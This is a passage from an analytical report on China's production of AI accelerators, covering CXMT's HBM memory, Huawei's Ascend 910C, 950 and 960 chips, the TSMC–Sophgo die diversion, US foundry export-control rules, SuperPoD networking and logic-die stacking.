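| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | On Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
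| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |

The gap in controls on via etching is the most useful to CXMT, because every HBM die needs that step and a Japanese machine can do it. The MATCH Act as introduced would close the gap. CXMT expected BIS to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of equipment, according to Patel and colleagues. They consider the restrictions on the newest South Korean bonding machines less important, since CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

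CXMT also does not have to do every step itself. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make and stack their own dies, but in China the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to process and stack CXMT's wafers. Patel and colleagues therefore argue that controls aimed only at CXMT would not work.

XMC is the furthest along of the other memory makers. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. JHICC and SwaySure could have meaningful capacity by 2030. YMTC has useful experience with hybrid bonding, which it uses in its flash memory chips. The method joins copper pads directly and fits far more connections into the same area than solder bumps do.

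Huawei has started designing its own HBM. Downing reports that Huawei is already shipping such memory without naming the manufacturer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes another design with twice the data-pin density of the two Korean companies' current products. Huawei and CXMT will present memory research at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). A denser interface would give each stack more bandwidth, but Huawei still needs a factory that can produce the memory in volume.

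Epoch AI thinks CXMT could increase its HBM wafer capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. It infers from Huawei's published plans that Huawei expects Chinese memory to reach a level somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will be making newer generations by then.

### Low-power DRAM as a substitute

An accelerator can also use LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. It is cheaper than HBM and needs no stacking with vias, and CXMT already makes it in large quantities. A chip that uses LPDDR gets as much capacity as one that uses HBM but less bandwidth, because LPDDR has far fewer data lines.

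Huawei appears to have done this with one version of its Ascend 950. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but half the 910C's bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from the specifications and from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have made a custom design that falls between the two types.

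The lower bandwidth is most noticeable when a model generates an answer. Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and has to read all of them for each token. At 1.6 terabytes a second, each pass takes 62.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 16 tokens a second for each user. At 4 terabytes a second, the HBM version of the Ascend 950 could reach 40 tokens a second. Serving many users at once raises the total output of both chips, but each user still waits two and a half times as long on the slower one.

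Reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic, so the slower memory matters less there. The low-power chip has roughly half the arithmetic speed and half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, so the ratio between the two is similar. It can do about 625 8-bit operations for every byte it reads, and the H100 can do about 590.

The same holds for the parts of training that process whole batches of text, but not for reinforcement learning on answers the model writes. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. Huawei seems to see LPDDR as a stopgap, since none of the later chips in its plans up to 2029 has such low bandwidth.

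### Does memory or logic limit output?

Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every available logic die, but expected it to make about 300,000 with CXMT's memory alone. They also noted that during trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

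Events in 2026 mostly support the view that HBM, rather than logic dies, limits China's output of AI chips. Over the summer, Huawei raised the price of an accelerator card with HBM by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) attributes the increases to the cost of HBM, but a shortage of logic dies would also raise prices, so the increases are not decisive on their own. CXMT's decision to start production with yields of 20% to 30% is stronger evidence. So is the report in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, since this would not help a company that was short of logic dies.

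The quantities also suggest that memory limits production more than logic dies do. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier for SMIC, one wafer supplies 50 working dies for the Ascend 950, which uses two. The 240,000 accelerators that Chinese HBM can support in 2026 would need only about 1,000 logic wafers a month, even with 20% packaging losses, while the lowest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is 20,000 wafers a month. Even in JPMorgan's cautious forecast, Huawei has enough dies in 2026 for at least 400,000 two-die accelerators, more than the domestic memory allows.

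The argument that SMIC's capacity is the main constraint is stronger for companies without a guaranteed share of its wafers. Liang and Li, who made that argument, compared SMIC's capacity with chip design rather than memory, but they described 15 designers competing for the same production lines. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

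Low-power memory (LPDDR) also lets Huawei make more chips than its HBM supply allows, though the memory is slower. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them without HBM, so the prediction holds only for chips with HBM. Huawei could turn to LPDDR again, and there is enough of it that SMIC's wafer supply or packaging capacity would then limit production.

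For accelerators with HBM, memory is the tighter constraint in 2026, but it should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. By the earlier calculation, matching 100,000 HBM wafers a month would take more than 13,000 logic wafers, and considerably more if CXMT's yields improve. Huawei's later chips will probably also need more silicon each. SMIC could then become the bottleneck again, especially if its advanced capacity is nearer to 20,000 wafers a month than to the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027.

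## Ascend 910C: a Chinese chip with foreign parts

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main accelerator in 2025. Huawei designed the chip, but TSMC made many of its logic dies and South Korean companies made its memory.

The Ascend 910C package holds two logic dies of about 665 mm² each and eight stacks of HBM totalling 128 gigabytes. It is roughly two older Ascend 910Bs in one package, and the same logic die fits either product, according to Patel and colleagues. The 910C does roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 79% of the H100's rate. It has 60% more memory than the H100 and nearly the same memory bandwidth. But it uses 1,330 mm² of logic silicon, compared with at most about 850 mm² in the H100's single die, so it does only about half as much arithmetic per square millimetre.

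The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500 by the US measure. Each of its two dies contributes about 6,250, so even one die exceeds the 4,800 threshold for the strictest control.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025. Huawei sells some of its chips in the CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 of them into one scale-up domain.

### What the teardowns found

In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a logic die from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that a later teardown of the 910C also found TSMC logic, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

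A teardown is strong evidence about the units examined, but analysts open only a few. SMIC also makes Ascend dies, so other 910Cs may well contain logic dies made in China, and the teardowns cannot show what proportion do. The memory finding is easier to generalise because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in 2025.

Huawei had stockpiled most of the memory before the HBM controls, but American rules had barred TSMC from making its chips since 2020.

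### The Sophgo orders

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Reuters (2025) reported that the die in the 910B matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. After the teardown, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List two months later.

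Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they most likely ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's supply at more than 2.9 million. At 80 dies per wafer, TSMC would have needed at least 36,000 wafers. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, SMIC gets about 14 good dies of this size from a wafer, so it would have needed about 207,000 wafers to make the same number, or ten months of production on an advanced line of 20,000 wafers a month.

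Heim argued that TSMC should have refused the order whether or not it knew about Huawei. The die was visibly meant for AI, the customer was headquartered in China, and there was an obvious risk that the chips would go to a restricted company. TSMC says it is committed to complying with the law and is cooperating with the investigation.

Patel and colleagues believe that, besides the dies, Huawei also used shell companies to get network switches and a 5 nm data-centre processor from TSMC. If they are right, Huawei could use more of its SMIC wafers for accelerators.

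### Investigation and penalties

BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. A $1 billion fine would imply that the dies were worth at least $500 million, or about $170 each.

BIS had taken no public action against TSMC at that point. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending equipment to SMIC without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks this as the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. TSMC therefore cannot have paid close to $1 billion by February 2026, and no settlement appears to have become public since.

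The two precedents leave a wide range for an eventual fine. Applied Materials paid the maximum fine, twice the value of its shipments. Seagate had sold more than $1.1 billion of disk drives to Huawei and paid about a quarter of that. At Seagate's ratio, the fine on $500 million of dies would be less than $140 million.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Until 2025 a foundry needed a licence only if it had reason to think that a chip was restricted, and it depended partly on what its customer told it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed this burden with the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies now have to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre accelerator. They can overcome the presumption in three ways, which 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets out together with the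 changes of November 2026:

| Way to overcome the presumption | Requirement | Designers from China and other listed countries since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer | Still available |
| Foundry's check | The foundry itself verifies that the chip is below the limits | Closed |
| Packager's check | One of 24 approved companies packages the chip and verifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the standard limit) | Closed |

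A transistor count is harder to fake than a performance figure, because a foundry has the die's full layout and can estimate the count from its area, whereas the chip's speed also depends on how the customer later runs it. At the density of SMIC's N+2 process, reportedly a copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, a 665 mm² die could hold about 62 billion transistors, and even at half that density it would exceed the limit. Under this rule, TSMC could have made Sophgo's die only if the United States had approved the designer or granted a licence.

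A committee of US officials decides whether to approve a designer by looking at its compliance record, its safeguards against misuse and its ties to other companies, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. Designers that have not yet been through this process can have provisional "authorised" status. The foundry must run extra checks on these customers and report on them every quarter, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date a designer can count as authorised for only 180 days while it waits for a decision.

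### A year of doubt about the rule

The presumption matters only where a restricted chip needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the foundry rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it became unclear whether a foundry still had to check a designer based outside China. A front company in Singapore, for example, might have been able to obtain dies that TSMC could not have sent to Shenzhen.

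BIS extended a deadline in the foundry rule in April 2026, so it evidently still considered the rule to be in force. But a letter to the bureau on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites a Politico report from June that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. In August John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Moolenaar (2026) also asked whether BIS had found any chips diverted because foundries were not observing the rule, but no such case is public.

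### The revision of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, mainly concerns computing power rented abroad. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and makes approved or authorised status the only way for some designers to overcome the foundry presumption, however small the chip. This applies to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

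The revision is described as targeting Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split an accelerator into chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and order them from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. At the density used above, that limit corresponds to a die of about 320 mm², and a buyer could make a useful accelerator by connecting many such dies. The revision addresses how a buyer might have adapted to the 2025 rule. It would not have been needed to stop the Sophgo dies, which were far larger than that.

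A front company in Japan or Germany that hides its Chinese parent can still use all three routes, at least for chips below the limit. The revision also hurts honest companies, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the two routes that BIS has now restricted. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, and 이 expects them and Samsung's foundry to lose business.

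The revision could indirectly reduce Huawei's supply of wafers. In 2025 the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo had TSMC make processors they had designed themselves. Patel and colleagues thought this helped Huawei because it left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. Phone processors are logic chips well below 16 nm, so TSMC must presume that they are restricted too. If the United States does not approve their Chinese designers or grant licences, some of those orders could move to SMIC and compete with Ascend for the same production lines.

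### How much of the output was Chinese

Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence that China could mass-produce accelerators despite the controls, as a rough count of the logic dies shows. The table uses the shipment figures of Patel and colleagues and the 20% packaging loss that Epoch AI assumes. It treats every Ascend shipped in 2025 other than the 910C as a single-die 910B, and the range for 2024 allows for the possibility that up to half of the chips were 910Cs.

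| Year | Ascends shipped | Dies in finished chips | Dies needed with packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 0.5–0.8 million | 0.6–1.0 million |
| 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Both years | 1.3 million | 2.0–2.2 million | 2.5–2.8 million |

The 2.9 million TSMC dies would have been enough for every Ascend shipped in both years, so shipments alone don't show that SMIC supplied any dies. Huawei did use SMIC dies too, which left some of the TSMC dies unused. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the remaining TSMC dies to last up to nine more months.

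Direct estimates of SMIC's contribution differ widely. JPMorgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 dies made for Huawei by Chinese factories in 2025 would be enough for 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends for that year as far too low. It was far too low as a count of everything Huawei shipped, but it is not far from the number of chips with Chinese-made logic dies that JPMorgan's estimate allows.

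Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, more than that year's shipments required. They also say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. These claims are hard to reconcile unless most of SMIC's dies came late in the year, after Huawei had packaged many of its chips.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei first. Such rationing fits the lower estimate better. The committee goes too far when it calls illegal purchases from Taiwan the "only path" for Huawei to meet Chinese demand, since SMIC was already making some Ascend dies. But Huawei depended almost entirely on foreign memory, so it could have built hardly any 910Cs from Chinese parts alone, whatever SMIC's yields were.

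This makes 2026 the first real test of the domestic supply chain, although some chips will still depend on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for the year, 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign memory that was stockpiled or was smuggled in 2025, and some of these may contain the last of the TSMC dies. Another 80,000 are newer chips with smuggled memory. Chips with foreign memory make up 34% of the year's total but about 43% of its peak computing performance, because a 910C is faster than the Ascend 950 that SMIC now makes to replace it.

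The other 990,000 chips would still exceed Huawei's entire output in 2025. The 990,000 figure is an estimate based partly on Huawei's plans, and it includes a forecast of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that already looks high. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will be able to get foreign memory for new Ascends only through smuggling or a change in export controls.

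## Ascend 950 and its successors: a chip designed around the restrictions

Huawei has to make the Ascend 950, its main accelerator of 2026, without TSMC's logic dies and mostly without South Korean memory. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he expected mainland China to lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". Huawei's strategy is to design for the nodes it can get and connect many weaker chips into large systems.

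### One logic die, two chips

Each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies of about 400 mm², compared with two of 665 mm² in the 910C. It is also slower, performing 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H100, while the 910C has 0.79 times the TPP of an H100. Per square millimetre of logic, the 950 and 910C are almost equally fast.

Because the Ascend 950 has smaller dies, Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 is weaker. At the defect rate used earlier to illustrate SMIC's yields, a wafer yields 25 Ascend 950s, which total about 12.5 H100e, or seven 910Cs, which total 5.5.

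SMIC makes the 950 on its N+3 process, which is about a fifth denser than N+2. Arithmetic per square millimetre rose less than it could have. Huawei instead used some of the area to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascends apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once (SIMD), which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. The 950 adds SIMT, the method behind Nvidia's CUDA, in which many small threads run the same instruction on their own data. Huawei also cut the smallest unit of memory access from 512 to 128 bytes, which helps when a program's data are scattered in memory.

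Huawei packages the same Ascend 950 logic die with two kinds of memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Xu called both memories Huawei's own HBM, but the memory in the 950PR is probably closer to the low-power DRAM in phones. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, when China made hardly any HBM, and the 950DT was due in the fourth quarter. Offering two versions lets Huawei sell hundreds of thousands of chips without HBM and save its HBM for decode and training, which need it.

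A prefill chip would make some sense even without export controls. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. But Nvidia's customers can choose between that chip and much faster ones.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | About 4,500 |
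| 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | 13,500 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB (also a 96 GB version) | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits and about four and a half times as fast at 8 bits. The 8-bit comparison is the better guide for training, which mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and half as much as the B300, so it compares best in decode.

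The 950DT used to compare well on price too. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives both chips the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the earlier estimate was right, the 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 offers 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar and more than five times as much 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei can charge this much because Chinese companies cannot buy a B300 through normal channels.

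### Has the 950DT shipped?

Some 950DTs had probably reached customers by early December 2026, but there was no reliable count. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that Huawei announced at Huawei Connect in September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, its largest systems, were already in large-scale commercial use. Xu had described that system a year earlier as built from 950DTs. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters from 30 September in China and from 30 November abroad. Amir's *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters* (2026) reported on 9 December that the foreign service was running. This is good evidence that Ascend 950s are in use, but a cluster could consist of 950PRs rather than 950DTs.

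The evidence on the 950DT itself is about orders. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Huawei blamed the price increase on tight component supply, and it probably cannot fill such orders quickly. CXMT's HBM3E comes too late to reach many finished accelerators in 2026, so most 950DTs delivered that year must contain either smuggled memory or an older generation of Chinese memory. DeepSeek's order alone would take at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the year, and that estimate looks high.

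*华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reports a much larger figure, more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs in use, which is almost certainly a mistake. Caijing's text and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both give that number for the older 910C systems. Even at 1,024 chips each, 1,000 of the newer systems would contain about as many Ascend 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year.

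### From 384 chips to 8,192

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by putting more of them into one scale-up domain. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the system that runs the CloudMatrix 384 cloud service, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Copper cables connect the chips within a rack, and optical fibres connect the racks. The network is non-blocking, so each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others even when all of them are sending at once.

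The whole system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly equal to 303 H100s. Huawei had installed just over 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If all are full size, they contain at least 384,000 chips.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. The full system fills 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only network equipment, and takes up 1,000 square metres. Huawei planned to start selling it in the fourth quarter of 2026. The machine it showed publicly in July had 1,024 chips, according to 董, so the systems in use by September may have been much smaller than the full design.

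| System | Chips in the scale-up domain | Sending speed per chip | Non-blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |

Huawei's 8,192-chip network and Nvidia's 72-chip rack work differently, so comparing their chip counts is misleading. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, and all 72 can do so at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups through a further layer of switches. Each chip can send data into this network at 1 terabyte a second, but data for a distant chip must then cross links shared with many other chips.

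For example, if the links out of each group could carry only a quarter of what its 1,024 chips can send, each chip would have 0.25 terabytes a second for traffic leaving the group. If every chip exchanged data equally with all the others, seven-eighths of its traffic would leave the group, so it could send only 0.29 terabytes a second in total (0.25 ÷ 0.875). That is less than a chip in CloudMatrix 384 can send. Huawei has not published the real capacity of these links, so outsiders cannot calculate how the SuperPoD would perform.

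Software can avoid much of the problem by keeping heavy traffic local. In training, for example, the chips in a rack can add up their gradients first and send on only the total. Large domains also suit models that contain many "experts" but use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The messages between experts are tiny, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

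Huawei has published two figures for the benefit of SuperPoDs in training. In its own simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips built from 4,096-chip SuperPoDs achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers. At the same conference, Yang Chaobin, who runs Huawei's main infrastructure business, said utilisation in a cluster of that size rose from 20% to 35%, or 1.75 times as high, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. Neither figure was measured on a customer's training run, and the eight-chip server is a weak baseline because Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips.

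Huawei's own comparison with Nvidia also shows how weak its individual chips are. Xu claimed 6.7 times the computing power of NVL144, Nvidia's next rack, for a SuperPoD with 56.8 times as many processors. Nvidia was then counting each die separately, but has since renamed the rack NVL72 because it holds 72 packages. If packages are counted instead, Huawei uses 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia chip is about 17 times as fast as a Huawei chip.

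### What the network costs in power and reliability

Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so a system of 160 cabinets depends on optical links. An optical module at each end of a link converts between electrical signals and light. These modules use power, and they fail more often than copper cables.

By Huawei's figures, its next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, would need 48,000 ordinary optical modules for its 4,096 chips, or almost 12 per chip. Huawei plans to use 5,500 larger optical engines instead, which it calls Hi-ONE, and expects to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. The saved power could run almost 800 more accelerators at 700 watts each.

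The Hi-ONE engines sit close to the chip, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance before it becomes light. The industry's main alternative puts the optics and the switch chip on the same base. 王 (2026) explains in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* that this alternative performs better, but if one engine fails, technicians usually cannot replace it separately. Huawei gave up some performance to keep its engines replaceable.

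Replacement matters when a system has so many parts. At the same ratio of modules to chips, a full Atlas 950 with ordinary modules would need about 96,000 of them. Even if a module lasted 500 years on average, one would fail about every two days. A failure need not stop the system, because Huawei's hardware detects a broken optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another.

Huawei expects the new engines to double the time the Atlas 960 runs without a fault. If an engine fails as often as one of the modules it replaces, the doubling implies that the modules would have caused more than half of all faults. That is hard to reconcile with Xu's claim in 2025 that Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable. Huawei also promises 99.8% availability, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year.

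Assembly is another risk. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with a rack of 72 chips, and a full Atlas 950 has more than 100 times as many.

### The roadmap of September 2026

At Huawei Connect in September 2026, Wang Tao, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced that the company would split the Ascend 960 into two chips and release both earlier than planned. Epoch AI's analysis still uses the older date of late 2027.

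| Product | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT (decode and training) | Q4 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR (prefill) | Q4 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | Q3 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Q4 2027, up to 15,488 chips | Second half of 2027, 4,096 chips |

The 960DT doubles the 950's speed to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It will be the first Ascend to match the H100's 8-bit speed, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which is more bandwidth than the B300 has. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports twice the expected 4-bit speed for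 the 960PR. The 2025 roadmap listed 4,000 trillion operations a second, so the new figure should be about 8,000 trillion.

The new dates change one of Epoch AI's main comparisons. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in computing power per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, apparently by comparing Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter, the lead over Huawei's best training chip will be about half that for most of the year. The 970 is still due in 2028, so the new dates don't change Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will be roughly four years behind at that point.

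The 960DT's memory is the weakest part of the plan. Its capacity and bandwidth exactly match those of eight twelve-layer stacks of HBM3E. CXMT's first HBM3E performs more like HBM3 in tests, and twelve layers are harder to stack than eight. The logic is less doubtful, because SMIC already makes the 950 on the process that Epoch AI expects for the 960. But SMIC and its packagers need about eight months to turn a wafer into an accelerator, so production of chips for delivery in March 2027 had to start by July 2026. A small first batch in early 2027 is more likely than large volumes.

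The schedule for the large system, the Atlas 960, has moved less than the chip's. 董 gives the third quarter of 2027 for an air-cooled version and the fourth for a liquid-cooled one, while 王 gives the third quarter for the liquid-cooled version. The system now has 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the planned number, but it matches the 8-bit speed and total memory of a full Atlas 950 with 8,192. In 2025 Huawei promised to nearly double the Atlas 950's chip count, but it has used the faster chip to halve it instead. A smaller system needs fewer optical links and fewer layers of switches, so the retreat looks sensible. Huawei calls the new system the largest in the industry, which would be wrong if anyone were already running an Atlas 950 with all 8,192 chips.

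Huawei would build larger clusters by connecting many SuperPoDs. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* described a plan for almost a million chips in 2027. Huawei now gives a maximum of 512,000 chips for its standard design and a million for a more elaborate one. A million chips would be two-thirds of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so supply will limit such clusters long before the network does. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply cannot keep up with demand.

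### More silicon in each package

Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the 970. Very little of that can come from finer transistors. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to move to N+4, which is about 20% denser. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, better circuit design, or higher clock speeds.

If all of the increase came from more silicon, the 960 would need about 1,600 mm² of logic and the 970 about 2,700 mm². Huawei could build such a 960 from two 800 mm² dies or four 400 mm² dies. At the illustrative defect rate, a wafer supplies enough good dies for only four chips with the larger dies but 12 with the smaller ones, so Huawei has a strong reason to keep its dies small and combine more of them in each package.

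Packaging then becomes harder. If each die or memory stack had a 98% chance of being packaged without a fault, a 950DT with two logic dies and four stacks would succeed 89% of the time, and a 960DT with four logic dies and eight stacks 78% of the time. Each failed 960DT would also waste twice as much silicon and memory as a failed 950DT.

A bigger package does not increase the computing power a wafer yields. Twelve such 960s have about the same computing power as 25 Ascend 950s. The larger chip mainly reduces the number of network links, because developers need fewer chips for the same work. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

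### LogicFolding

LogicFolding, the stacking of logic dies, is Huawei's long-term plan for getting past SMIC's density limit. The solder bumps in HBM stacks are too large and too far apart for logic, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which YMTC already uses for flash memory. The factory polishes the surfaces of two dies until they are extremely flat, aligns them, and fuses their copper pads together. The connections are dense enough for designers to split a block of logic between the two dies.

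Signals in a folded block can travel through a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening that path allows a higher clock speed. Short wires also need fewer buffers, the circuits that keep a signal from slowing down, which saves area and power.

Folding by itself widens the gap between a chip's arithmetic and the connections that feed it. Memory and network connections run along the edges of a die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, so arithmetic grows faster than connections. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic without adding any edge. Huawei therefore also wants to bond memory directly above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole face of the die.

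The first folded chip, the Kirin processor for the 2026 Mate 90 phone, has two layers in parts of its design. According to Huawei figures reported by Epoch AI, folding raised the chip's density by 54% and its peak clock speed by 13%, and cut its power use by 41%. The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one, so it does not mean that SMIC fits more transistors on a wafer. A folded Ascend would use more wafers than a flat one with the same footprint.

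Huawei expects the transistor density of its phone chips to rise from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. It equates the 2031 density with a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers of today's logic would reach about 310 million, so reaching 400 million requires a third layer, denser cells or both. Even then, Epoch AI expects the chip to trail a real 1.4 nm process in power efficiency, yield and cost.

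Phone processors come first because they are small, cool and sold in the tens of millions, which gives engineers a lot of practice. The yield objection to a folded Ascend follows from the size of its dies. If a factory bonds untested dies, a stack works only when both happen to be good:

| Die | Yield of one die | Chance that two untested dies both work |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
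| Ascend 950 logic die, about 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Near the maximum size, 800 mm² | 12% | About 1% |

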